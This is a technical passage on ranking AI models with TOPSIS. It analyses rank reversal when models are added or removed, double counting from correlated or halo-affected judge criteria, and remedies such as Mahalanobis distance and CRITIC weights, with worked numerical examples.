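Even that increase does not change the TOPSIS ranking of these eight models. With MATH-500 and Arena-Hard as two equally weighted criteria, the order is the same whether the scores come from the 0 to 5 scale or the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, under both vector and min-max normalisation. However, the models were far apart, with Arena-Hard averages from 42.3 to 96.4 on the 0 to 5 scale. Dominance fixed the order of 26 of the 28 pairs, so the choice of scale or normalisation could do little to change the ranking.

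## Rank reversal when a model is added or removed

Removing a model from a TOPSIS table can change the order of the rest. In the worked example, vector normalisation puts A (9 for accuracy, 6 for clarity) ahead of B (7 and 8) by 0.652 to 0.594, with C (5 and 6) last. If the evaluator removes C, B ranks first by 0.533 to 0.467, even though the scores of A and B do not change and both models dominate C.

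A rank reversal is a change in the order of two models caused by adding or removing a third, with all scores and weights unchanged. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include changes that result from a new comparison scale or weighting procedure.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Rank reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For a ranking of models, this principle requires the order of any two models to depend only on their own scores and on the weights. A third model is irrelevant to the comparison between models A and B even if it is the best in the table.

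Kenneth Arrow made the principle famous in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which asks how a society can combine its members' preferences. In Arrow's version, society's ranking of two options should depend only on how each member ranks those two. Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, distinguish this from their own subject, which is how the arithmetic of TOPSIS lets an added option affect the others.

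A weighted average of scores on a fixed scale satisfies the principle, because each model's total depends only on its own scores. In TOPSIS, other models can affect how two models compare, through the divisors and the reference points. Costa and colleagues find the same two causes of rank reversal in their review of earlier work.

The debate over rank reversal began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that adding an option almost identical to an existing one could change the order of the original options. The original AHP divides the priorities on each criterion by their total, so an extra option changes every option's share.

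Shih, Shyur and Hu credit Triantaphyllou with the first report of rank reversal in TOPSIS, in 2001. But *Rank disagreement* (Buede and Maxwell, 1995) had already listed TOPSIS among three methods that allowed reversals according to the literature. *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method* (García-Cascales and Lamata, 2012) later proposed changes to Hwang and Yoon's algorithm to prevent reversals. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method.

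### Moved reference points

Deleting C changes both the divisors and the anti-ideal point, but only the change in the anti-ideal point is large enough to reverse the order. Moving only the anti-ideal point would put B ahead by 0.516 to 0.484. Changing only the divisors, with the anti-ideal point still at C's position, would keep A ahead by 0.637 to 0.603.

Adding C lowers the anti-ideal point on accuracy from 7 to 5. A's distance from that point doubles, from 2 accuracy points to 4. B also gains 2 accuracy points of distance, but its existing distance was all in clarity. The two combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so B's total distance grows by only about 37%. Neither model's distance to the ideal point changes, apart from the small effect of the divisors. Adding C therefore helps A more than B, even though C ranks below both.

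C doesn't have to be very weak to have this effect. If its clarity score stays at 6, any accuracy score below about 6.4 puts A first.

Adding another weak model can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the evaluator adds E, which scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, to the table with A, B and C. E lowers the anti-ideal point on clarity, which helps B for the same reason that C helped A. B, which led before C was added, now leads A again by 0.716 to 0.666. A and B dominate C and E, so neither C nor E could rank first, but an evaluator can still decide whether A or B wins by choosing which weak models to include.

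In a larger example, Costa and colleagues rank ten options on four criteria, using min-max normalisation, and then add an eleventh, which comes last with a closeness of 0.072. The option that had ranked first keeps its closeness of 0.712, but the third-placed option rises from 0.618 to 0.721 and takes first place. Another option falls from sixth to ninth.

### Copies and similar models

A reversal can also occur when the highest and lowest scores stay the same. In a table with only A and B, B leads by 0.533 to 0.467. Adding exact copies of B changes only the divisors. The ideal point still combines A's accuracy with B's clarity, and the anti-ideal point still combines B's accuracy with A's clarity.

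With $k$ models identical to B in the table, including the original, the normalised leads are

$$L_A=\frac{2}{\sqrt{81+49k}},\qquad L_B=\frac{2}{\sqrt{36+64k}}.$$

Each copy adds 64 to the sum of squares for clarity and 49 to the sum for accuracy, so B's lead on clarity shrinks faster than A's lead on accuracy.

| Copies of B added | Closeness of A | Closeness of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 0.533 | B |
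| 1 | 0.489 | 0.511 | B |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.493 | A |
| Very many | 0.533 | 0.467 | A |

In any table of two models where neither dominates the other, copying one always lowers its closeness under vector normalisation. The copy enlarges every column's divisor, but by a larger proportion in the columns where the copied model scores higher, so its leads shrink more than its deficits.

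Copies can also displace the winner of a larger table. In the table with A, B and C, three extra copies of A are enough to put B first, by 0.619 to 0.610. Copies affect sum normalisation in much the same way. Exact copies don't affect max or min-max normalisation, because these methods use only the extreme scores.

Developers often release several versions of a model with similar strengths, though they rarely enter exact copies. Suppose B's developer enters two variants that each score 0.1 lower than B on both criteria. Adding them to the table with only A and B puts A ahead by 0.512 to 0.501. Two exact copies produced only a tie, but the variants put A ahead because they also lower the anti-ideal point on accuracy.

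A developer who fills the table with similar models may therefore hurt its own best entry and help a rival's model, even though the rival's answers have not changed. A developer trying to exploit TOPSIS would do better to enter one model that is very weak on the criterion where its main model is strong. This could also happen unintentionally. A small, cheap model that writes clearly but makes many factual errors would help whichever leading model is most accurate.

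Adding a single copy of a model matters less as the table grows. In a table of 50 broadly similar models, one more entry raises each divisor by about 1%, and by nearly the same proportion in every column, so it would take many similar entries to change the balance between columns noticeably. A larger table does not prevent a reference point from moving, because one very low score can set the anti-ideal point however many other models there are.

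### A test for any pair

An evaluator can check whether a newcomer has reversed a pair without comparing the whole ranking. Shih and colleagues rearrange the closeness formula into a comparison of two products. Model P ranks above model Q exactly when

$$\delta=D_P^{-}D_Q^{+}-D_P^{+}D_Q^{-}>0.$$

P does well on this test if it is far from the anti-ideal point and Q is far from the ideal point. The pair has reversed if $\delta$ is positive before a change and negative afterwards. With A as P and B as Q, $\delta$ is 0.0028 when C is in the table and −0.0023 when C is absent.

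Shih and colleagues illustrate the test with a choice between four fighter aircraft, adapted from Hwang and Yoon. They compare the aircraft on speed, range and payload, weighted equally, and use max normalisation. They then add another aircraft, F5, with a speed of 2.0, a payload of 21,000 and a range that varies. In the last column below, its range is 3,240, which is 1.2 times the previous maximum.

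| Aircraft | Speed | Range | Payload | Closeness before F5 | Closeness after F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 0.203 | 0.178 |
| F2 | 2.5 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 0.786 | 0.679 |
| F3 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 0.380 | 0.307 |
| F4 | 2.2 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 0.378 | 0.310 |
| F5 | 2.0 | 3,240 | 21,000 | – | 0.737 |

F3 starts slightly ahead of F4. F3 has the longer range and larger payload, while F4 is faster. If F5's range is 2,700, no maximum changes and the order of the original four stays the same. As F5's range increases beyond that, the divisor for the range column grows and F3's advantage in range counts for less. F4's advantage in speed counts as much as before, so F4 eventually moves ahead.

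Shih and colleagues report that the ranking changes when the new maximum range is more than 1.2 times the old one. Recalculating from their table gives a lower threshold of about 1.13, or a range of roughly 3,050.

This pair was almost tied, and Shih and colleagues conclude that reversals are likely only when the margin is small. They suggest checking pairs whose closeness differs by less than 0.001. That threshold would miss many reversals, including the one in the worked example, where A led B by 0.058, and the one in Costa and colleagues' table, where the former winner led its successor by 0.094.

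Even the fighter data can produce a reversal across a large score gap if the evaluator uses min-max normalisation. F2 leads F4 by 0.586 to 0.497 before F5 is added, but falls behind F4 when F5's range is about 2.6 times the previous maximum. If the evaluator also replaces straight-line distance with city-block distance, which adds the gaps on all criteria, the order changes when F5's range is about twice the previous maximum.

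### When the four guarantees fail

Shih and colleagues also try to identify when adding a model can reverse the order of two others, P and Q. They assume max normalisation and a new model that affects one criterion, and they consider four scenarios in which P initially ranks above Q. They conclude that a reversal is possible in only one scenario, but counterexamples show that it is also possible in the other three.

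| Effect of the newcomer | Conclusion of Shih and colleagues | Does the conclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion's maximum does not change | No reversal | Only if the minimum also stays fixed |
| The maximum rises, and Q is better than P on that criterion | No reversal | No |
| The maximum rises, and P is better than Q on that criterion | Reversal possible | Yes, as F3 and F4 show |
| The maximum rises, and P and Q are equal on that criterion | No reversal | No |

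In the worked example, the ranking reverses even though the maximums stay fixed. With max normalisation and only two models, B leads A by 0.529 to 0.471. Adding C leaves both maximums unchanged but lowers the minimum for accuracy, which puts A ahead of B by 0.640 to 0.601. Shih and colleagues' scenario mentions only the ideal point, although the remedy they later recommend requires both reference points to stay fixed.

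Raising the maximum for a criterion can change the order of two models with the same score on it, even though it affects both scores equally. Suppose judges score three models from 0 to 10 on three equally weighted criteria. P scores 5.1, 5 and 5, Q scores 10, 0 and 5, and R scores 0, 10 and 5. A fourth model, S, is then added, with scores of 5, 5 and 10.

The distances below leave out the common weight, which has no effect on closeness.

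| Model | Distance to anti-ideal | Distance to ideal before S | Closeness before S | Distance to ideal after S | Closeness after S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.860 | 0.454 |
| Q | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.118 | 0.472 |
| R | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.118 | 0.472 |
| S | 0.866 | – | – | 0.707 | 0.551 |

P moved from first to last even though its scores did not change and it still ties with Q and R on the criterion that S affected.

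Before S is added, all three models tie for the highest score on the third criterion, so that criterion adds nothing to any distance. The first two criteria place the models in a square, with the anti-ideal point at one corner and the ideal point at the opposite corner. P lies almost in the middle, while Q and R are at the other two corners. P is therefore closer than Q to both reference points.

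When S scores 10 on the third criterion, the ideal point moves straight up from the square by 0.5. The anti-ideal point stays where it was, because the lowest score on that criterion is still 5 out of a new maximum of 10. Every original model now has the same extra gap of 0.5 to the ideal point, at a right angle to its old distance. This lengthens a short distance more than a long one, so P's distance grows by 0.160 and Q's by 0.118.

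In algebra, the newcomer adds the same amount $h=0.25$ to both squared distances to the ideal point. P stays ahead only if

$$(D_P^{-})^2\big((D_Q^{+})^2+h\big)-(D_Q^{-})^2\big((D_P^{+})^2+h\big)>0,$$

where the distances are the ones before S arrived. The left side equals the old difference, which was positive, plus $h\big((D_P^{-})^2-(D_Q^{-})^2\big)$. This last term is negative because P is closer to the anti-ideal point than Q is. With the numbers above, the left side is $0.020-0.490h$, so the order reverses once $h$ exceeds about 0.041. S would need a score of only about 6.3 on the third criterion.

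As Shih and colleagues observe, the squared distances of P and Q change by equal amounts, but it does not follow that the comparison of products must keep the same sign. Changing P's third score from 5 to 4.99 also refutes the guarantee for cases where Q is better than P on the affected criterion. P still leads before S is added and falls behind Q afterwards, by 0.453 to 0.472.

In this example, P is a balanced model, while Q and R are each excellent on one criterion and useless on another. Adding a model that excels on a criterion where all three are equal moves P below both Q and R, which is an unwelcome result for model evaluation.

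### Is a reversal an error?

Some researchers treat reversals as evidence against a ranking method. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) tested two versions of ELECTRE, another family of multi-criteria methods, by replacing a non-winning option with a worse one. The winner sometimes changed, which they considered a reason to doubt the rankings. TOPSIS can fail the same test. When it ranks A and B alongside a model that scores 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, B comes first. Replacing that model with C, which is less accurate and no clearer, puts A first.

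Thomas Saaty, who invented the AHP, did not think rank reversals were necessarily errors. In *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984), he and Vargas defended them against Belton and Gear's criticism using the idea of relative measurement. If people judge options only in relation to one another, the options have no fixed scores that should stay the same when another is added. Adding an option changes the comparisons, so it may legitimately change the ranking.

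This argument is most convincing when scarcity matters. A collector may prefer one print to another because it is unusual, then change their mind after learning there are hundreds of copies. Saaty later distinguished such cases from those where the order should stay the same, and offered a version of the AHP for each.

Belton and Gear replied that the weights must change when the normalisation changes. A weight of 0.5 has no fixed meaning if the unit it applies to depends on the list of options. Under min-max normalisation, for example, adding C widens the range of accuracy scores from 2 points to 4, so each accuracy point counts half as much under the same weight. An evaluator whose priorities have not changed should raise the weight to compensate.

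This adjustment restores the old order in a weighted average but not in TOPSIS, because the reference points still move. Suppose an evaluator considers one accuracy point worth one clarity point, and A and B tie at 0.500 when they are the only models in the table. The evaluator then adds C and adjusts the weights so that one accuracy point is still worth one clarity point. A now leads B by 0.667 to 0.586, although their scores and the evaluator's priorities haven't changed.

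Shih and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that the published examples mostly demonstrate the effect of the weights, not true rank reversal. In one well-known example, each of four options is the best on a different one of four criteria. No option dominates another, so each can rank first if its strongest criterion receives enough weight. The other three options can then follow in any of six orders, which gives 24 possible rankings.

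An order that reverses when a model is added is fragile. In the worked example, adding C lowers the accuracy weight that A needs to rank first from about 0.53 to 0.46, so the order reverses only for an evaluator whose accuracy weight lies between those two values. Evaluators who care much more about accuracy would choose A with or without C, and those who care much more about clarity would choose B.

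But the objection does not explain reversals, because the weights stay fixed when C enters the table and so cannot have changed the order. Shih and colleagues themselves accept that adding or removing an option can cause a reversal with fixed weights. Still, no example can avoid the objection entirely, because TOPSIS always ranks a model above any model it dominates. A reversal can therefore occur only between two models that each have some advantage over the other, as F3 and F4 also do.

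Comparing models two at a time doesn't always reveal a true order, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose judges score three models on three equally weighted criteria. X scores 9, 7 and 5, Y scores 5, 9 and 7, and Z scores 7, 5 and 9. With vector normalisation, X beats Y by 0.572 to 0.428 when only those two are ranked. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. When all three are ranked together, they tie at 0.500. Removing Z then makes X the winner, removing X makes Y the winner, and removing Y makes Z the winner.

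For most rankings of AI models, independence is the more reasonable standard. A model's answers don't become less accurate because another developer releases a model with similar accuracy. Someone choosing between A and B needs to know which serves them better, and that doesn't depend on whether C was also tested. The list of models in an evaluation often reflects release dates, access and the evaluator's budget, none of which should affect the choice.

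Adding a new model can still give a buyer useful information. A clarity score of 8 may seem excellent until another model scores 10, and the buyer might then decide to demand more clarity. That would be a good reason to reconsider the weights openly, but not to let the formula change the trade-off automatically. Relative measurement also makes more sense when someone wants a group of models with different strengths, because a second copy of B would add little to the group. But choosing a good combination is a different task from ranking individual models, and closeness doesn't measure how well models complement one another.

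### How often reversals occur

Simulations can compare how often methods reverse ranks, although the rates depend on how the researchers generate the options. Zanakis, Solomon and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-attribute decision making*, compared eight methods on simulated problems. According to Shih and colleagues, the weighted sum and the weighted product performed best, followed by TOPSIS, four versions of the AHP and ELECTRE. The weighted sum has an advantage when its scores stay fixed, because adding an option cannot change another option's total.

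*A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal* (Jiang, Liao and De Baets, 2024) tested thirty versions of twelve ranking methods. For methods that start from scores on criteria, as TOPSIS does, deleting the first- or last-ranked option was more likely to cause a reversal than deleting one from the middle. For methods that start from pairwise comparisons, the opposite was true. The result for score-based methods fits TOPSIS, where an option at either end of the ranking is more likely to have an extreme score and so set a reference point.

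In the worked example, a third model added to A and B can have any whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of the two criteria, which gives 100 possible models. With vector normalisation and equal weights, A ranks ahead of B when the added model is one of 36 of these. All 36 have an accuracy score of 6 or lower, and A and B both dominate 12 of them.

The count shows that a reversal doesn't require one carefully chosen newcomer. It doesn't mean that 36% of new models would cause a reversal in practice, because A and B are a close pair, real models' scores aren't evenly distributed, and a larger table may already contain a model weaker than the newcomer.

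The risk of rank reversal depends on how many pairs can reverse as well as how likely each one is to do so. In the table of eight models from Kim and colleagues' scale experiment, dominance leaves at most two of the 28 pairs able to reverse, however extreme an added model's scores. More pairs would be vulnerable in a table with more models that do well on some criteria and poorly on others.

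## Correlated criteria and double counting

Judges' scores on different criteria are usually positively correlated. TOPSIS can therefore count the same quality more than once, so the choice of criteria can decide which model ranks first. But correlation also leaves fewer pairs in which each model beats the other on at least one criterion, and only those pairs can reverse when an evaluator adds or removes a model.

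### Why scores correlate

Scores for correctness and completeness can correlate for three reasons. Strong models tend to be good at most things. The two criteria overlap in meaning, so a judge may mark an answer down twice for the same missing fact. The judge may also form an overall impression that influences both scores, which is called the halo effect.

A simple model shows why the correlation alone cannot separate these causes. Let model $i$'s score on criterion $j$ be $s_{ij}=G_i+T_{ij}+H_i$, where $G_i$ is the model's general ability, $T_{ij}$ is its particular strength on that criterion, and $H_i$ is the part of the judge's overall impression that the answers don't justify. If the three parts are unrelated to one another, the covariance between criteria $j$ and $l$ is

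$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,s_l)=\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(T_j,T_l)+\mathrm{Var}(H).$$

The terms stand for general ability, overlap in meaning and halo, in that order, but the score table contains only their sum.

Human ratings on different criteria can correlate as strongly as LLM judges' scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings. An LLM judge that produced the same correlation might be showing a halo effect, or it might be reproducing the human ratings.

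The same doubt applies to studies that find that several criteria reduce to one. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on each of five criteria and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between scores. Correctness, completeness and style had loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a single factor, where a loading of 1 would mean the factor fully determined the score. Safety and conciseness hardly loaded on it, at 0.10 and −0.10. An evaluator who gave each of the five criteria a weight of 0.2 would therefore give three fifths of the total weight to criteria that largely measure one thing.

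*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports severe factor collapse among popular judges on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. It also proposes measuring schematic adherence, the share of a judge's overall verdict that its scores on the stated criteria explain. If that share is low, the verdict depends on something outside the rubric. Factor collapse suggests that the columns are redundant, but it doesn't prove a halo effect, because better models may really write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled.

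Scoring the same answer in different ways gives cleaner evidence, because the answer's quality stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt. Neither the evaluated model's general ability nor overlap in meaning between the criteria can explain this shift.

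### An audit of halo

The most detailed measurement of halo in LLM judges comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then gave 2,377 student essays to 12 judges from four providers. The main halo estimate uses 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored each of these essays three times, on five competencies worth up to 200 points each.

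The raw correlations between a judge's competency scores averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli does not treat these as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on all five competencies. The audit instead fits a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts scores from separate estimates for the essay, the judge, the competency and the repetition:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_{\text{essay}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}}-\delta_{\text{competency}}-\rho_{\text{repetition}}-\tau_k.$$

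The left side is the log-odds of a score in category $k$ rather than the one below. $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, $\delta$ and $\rho$ adjust for the competency and the repetition, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching category $k$. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals for an essay are high on both grammar and argument, the judge liked the essay more than the model can account for. Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals on different competencies.

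Mean residual halo was 0.264, but it varied by judge, from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

This method can miss halo that the judges share. If all 12 judges overrate an essay because it sounds fluent, the Rasch model raises its estimate of the essay's quality, and little of the shared error appears in the residuals. The method can also misclassify a real correlation between competencies as halo. Each essay has only one quality parameter, so two competencies that depend on the same skill can leave correlated residuals even if the judge scores them perfectly.

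The comparison with human raters turned out to depend on the calibration, meaning which scores went into fitting the model. The planned analysis compared the judges' ENEM results with those of trained raters on two sets of English essays. Halo for the human raters averaged 0.148, which made the judges look worse. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted both groups together:

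| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, the typical judge now showed less halo than either human rater. The human scores had not changed, but their residual halo had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Sunkavalli warns that studies with different essays or calibrations cannot be compared on this measure, and considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than humans.

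The jump probably occurred because the judges greatly outnumbered the two human raters in the joint calibration, so the judges' scores largely determined each essay's estimated quality. A human who disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole would then have residuals that were correlated across traits. If this explanation is right, the second comparison favours the judges.

There is stronger evidence that asking for each competency in a separate call reduced halo, because the essays and judges stayed the same. In a follow-up test with 125 essays and six cheap judges, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch also have their LLM judges score one criterion at a time in their main runs, partly because of halo. For each of their three main judges, this cost less than twice as much as scoring the whole rubric at once.

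A score table for ranking models averages over many answers, which mostly cancels out impressions that vary at random from answer to answer, but not an impression that favours one model's style on every question. An essay audit cannot measure this consistent halo, because each essay has a different author.

### The square-root rule

The simplest case of double counting is a column that appears more than once. Suppose $k$ identical columns each have weight $w$, and two points differ by $g$ on each after normalisation. Their contribution to the squared distance is

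$$k\,(wg)^2=(\sqrt{k}\,w\,g)^2,$$

so TOPSIS treats them as one column with weight $\sqrt{k}\,w$. A weighted average adds the columns before comparing models and treats them as one column with weight $kw$. Four copies therefore double a criterion's influence in TOPSIS and quadruple it in a weighted average.

Even the smaller effect can change the winner. With only A (9 for accuracy, 6 for clarity) and B (7 and 8), A's normalised lead on accuracy is 0.175 and B's on clarity is 0.200, so B ranks first by 0.533 to 0.467. If the evaluator includes the accuracy column twice, A's lead becomes $\sqrt{2}\times0.175=0.248$, and A ranks first with a closeness of

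$$\frac{0.248}{0.248+0.200}=0.554.$$

The second column doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose the evaluator adds a criterion called factual precision, on which A scores 8.1 and B scores 7. A then wins by 0.504 to 0.496.

An evaluator who notices the overlap may divide the original weight between the two columns. That works in a weighted average but overcorrects in TOPSIS, where dividing a weight $w$ equally among $k$ identical columns leaves a combined influence of only $w/\sqrt{k}$. In the table with A, B and C (5 and 6), A leads when accuracy is one column with a weight of 0.5. Splitting it into two identical columns of 0.25 each puts B first by 0.644 to 0.570. To keep the original influence, each copy needs a weight of $w/\sqrt{k}$.

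If a detailed rubric splits accuracy into four sub-criteria, each with a quarter of accuracy's weight, and the four scores always move together, accuracy has half as much influence as it would as a single criterion.

When columns are only partly correlated, the combined squared gap between two models is still the sum of the squared gaps in each column. Correlation affects which model those gaps favour. Suppose two models, P and Q, differ by 0.1 on each of four weighted columns, and a model's lead is the square root of the summed squared gaps in the columns where it is ahead. If P is ahead on all four, its lead is 0.2 and Q's is zero. If each model is ahead on two, both leads are 0.141 and the models tie.

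A halo effect can make a criterion count twice even if it has only one column. Suppose judges let clear writing influence their accuracy scores, so that each score is three quarters accuracy and one quarter clarity. In the table with A, B and C, the accuracy scores change from 9, 7 and 5 to 8.25, 7.25 and 5.25. B then ranks first by 0.743 to 0.590, although A led before. A clarity share of about 9% would be enough to put B first. The evaluator cannot recover the original accuracy scores by correcting the weights without knowing how much clarity influenced the judges' scores.

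### Correlation makes dominance more common

If accuracy and clarity rise and fall together, the model that leads on one usually leads on the other. It then dominates its rival, and TOPSIS cannot reverse the pair. For two criteria with normally distributed scores and a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that one of two randomly chosen models dominates the other is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

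The effect is much larger with many criteria. The table shows the probability of dominance when every pair of criteria has the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability is exactly $2/(k+1)$ for $k$ criteria.

| Criteria | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |

Halo therefore makes a ranking more stable, whether or not it also reduces accuracy. If a judge gave each model one score and repeated it on every criterion, one model would dominate the other in every pair that did not tie, and no added model could change the order. The ranking would reproduce the judge's overall impression. Scoring each criterion in a separate call may improve the scores but leave more pairs able to reverse.

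The correlation also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures this with effective dimensionality, the number of independent criteria that a set of correlated criteria is roughly worth. If the correlation matrix of $k$ criteria has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$, and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between different criteria, then

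$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\overline{r^2}}.$$

Effective dimensionality equals $k$ when the criteria are uncorrelated and 1 when all are perfectly correlated. Wang analysed 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, which score models by accuracy rather than with LLM judges. Effective dimensionality was 2.11 for all 295 models but 4.80 for the better half. By the formula above, the typical correlation falls from about 0.65 to 0.37. General ability explains much of the difference between small and large models, but less of the difference between leading models. Dominance should therefore determine the order of fewer pairs when only leading models are ranked.

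### Does low dimensionality make reversal inevitable?

Wang also derives a result that seems to contradict this argument. The result, titled "Rank Reversal Inevitability", is that if $d_{\text{eff}}<n-1$, where $n$ is the number of models, then in some populations of models adding one model reverses the order of two others. In the main text, Wang restricts this to ranking methods that rescale the scores using the models being ranked, and adds a converse, that if $d_{\text{eff}}\geq n-1$, no reversal can occur under any "translation-invariant" method.

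Despite the title, the formal statement is only that some populations allow a reversal. It doesn't imply that every table with a low effective dimensionality allows one, or that stronger correlation makes reversals more likely, so it is compatible with the protective effect of dominance. Some tables that meet the condition can't reverse. For example, if three models score 9, 7 and 5 on both accuracy and clarity, the effective dimensionality is 1, which is below $n-1=2$, but each model dominates the next, so TOPSIS will never reverse them.

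The condition also doesn't distinguish vulnerable tables from safe ones, because almost every table meets it. The correlation matrix of $n$ models has at most $n-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $n-1$, and it can equal $n-1$ only if those eigenvalues are all the same. With five criteria and ten models, the condition holds even if the criteria are uncorrelated.

The table with A, B and C is one of the rare exceptions. Its accuracy and clarity scores have a correlation of exactly zero, so $d_{\text{eff}}=2=n-1$. TOPSIS with min-max normalisation is translation-invariant in the usual sense, since adding a constant to a column changes nothing. It ranks B ahead of A by 0.691 to 0.500. Adding a model that scores 7 for accuracy and 3 for clarity puts A ahead by 0.745 to 0.691, although the converse implies that B should stay ahead.

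Wang may mean something narrower by the term, because his examples are the raw mean, the median and the geometric mean. These methods calculate each model's overall score from its own scores alone, so they cannot produce a rank reversal, whatever the dimensionality.

The proof has a similar weakness. It assumes that the score vectors lie in a space with $d_{\text{eff}}$ dimensions, but effective dimensionality measures how evenly the variance is spread, and the scores can vary in many more directions. The reversal comes from the proof's last step, in which adding a model changes the normalisation or the weights, and that step doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

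Wang's experiment also suggests that normalisation causes rank reversal. Wang took 200 random sets of 12 strong models and ranked each set by the mean of the models' standardised scores. Adding models caused at least one reversal in 98% of the sets, averaging 8.29 reversals per set. Ranking the same sets by raw mean, median or geometric mean produced no reversals, although the correlations were identical. Wang therefore describes reversal as a property of "population-relative aggregators". The 98% figure applies to the standardised mean on accuracy benchmarks, so it isn't an estimate of how often TOPSIS would reverse a ranking based on judges' scores.

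### Mahalanobis distance

One proposed remedy for double counting replaces the straight-line distance in TOPSIS with Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations between criteria into account. For two points $x$ and $y$, the weighted version is

$$D_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}W\,\Sigma^{-1}W\,(x-y)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the normalised scores and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. If two columns are highly correlated, a gap that appears in both counts for little more than a gap in one. A difference that goes against the usual pattern counts for much more.

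The covariance matrix also cancels any rescaling of a column, so vector, max, sum, min-max and z-score normalisation all give the same ranking. The evaluator must calculate the matrix before applying the weights, or the weights would cancel too. In the table with A, B and C, where the correlation is zero, Mahalanobis distance gives the same result as z-score normalisation, with B ranked first by 0.667 to 0.536.

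The price is that dominance no longer guarantees a higher rank. Suppose judges score four models and the evaluator weights both criteria equally:

| Model | Accuracy | Clarity | Closeness with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 0.667 |
| P | 9 | 7 | 0.515 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With Mahalanobis distance, TOPSIS ranks Q above P, even though P is more accurate and equally clear. The correlation between the two criteria is 0.94, so a model with unequal scores is unusual. The ideal point has scores of 9 and 9, and P is 2.8 times as far from it as Q is. The proof that TOPSIS respects dominance requires a distance that adds one separate term per column, but Mahalanobis distance also includes products of gaps in different columns.

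The method needs a reliable covariance matrix, which a typical model comparison cannot provide. The matrix can be inverted only if there are fewer criteria than models and no column exactly duplicates another. Using the pseudoinverse instead would count two identical columns once. But if the columns differ slightly, Mahalanobis distance magnifies those differences, even when they are only noise.

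Correlation estimates from a dozen models are very uncertain. If the true correlation between two criteria is 0.8, the sample correlation $r$ will fall between about 0.42 and 0.94 in 95% of samples of 12 models. For two standardised columns, Mahalanobis distance multiplies the squared difference between the two gaps by a factor proportional to $1/(1-r)$, which varies tenfold across that range.

The problem grows with the number of criteria. Wang uses the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random matrices, to identify correlations that could be due to chance. For six unrelated criteria and 12 models, the law gives eigenvalues of the estimated correlation matrix between roughly 0.09 and 2.9, although the true values are all 1. Inverting this matrix gives the most influence to the combination of criteria that happened to vary least. Chance correlations would also reduce the estimated effective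 dimensionality from 6 to about 4, which an evaluator could mistake for redundancy.

The same difficulty arises with real benchmark data. Wang's estimates for the full set of 12 benchmarks became stable with about 100 models. On another benchmark, LiveBench, the scores of 19 leading models on its seven tasks gave no eigenvalue larger than random data could produce.

### Weights based on correlation

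CRITIC, short for Criteria Importance Through Intercriteria Correlation, keeps the ordinary distance and changes the weights. Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis introduced it in 1995. It gives criterion $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\sigma_j\sum_{l}(1-r_{jl}),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the column after min-max normalisation and $r_{jl}$ is its correlation with column $l$. A criterion gains weight if its scores vary widely and correlate weakly with the others.

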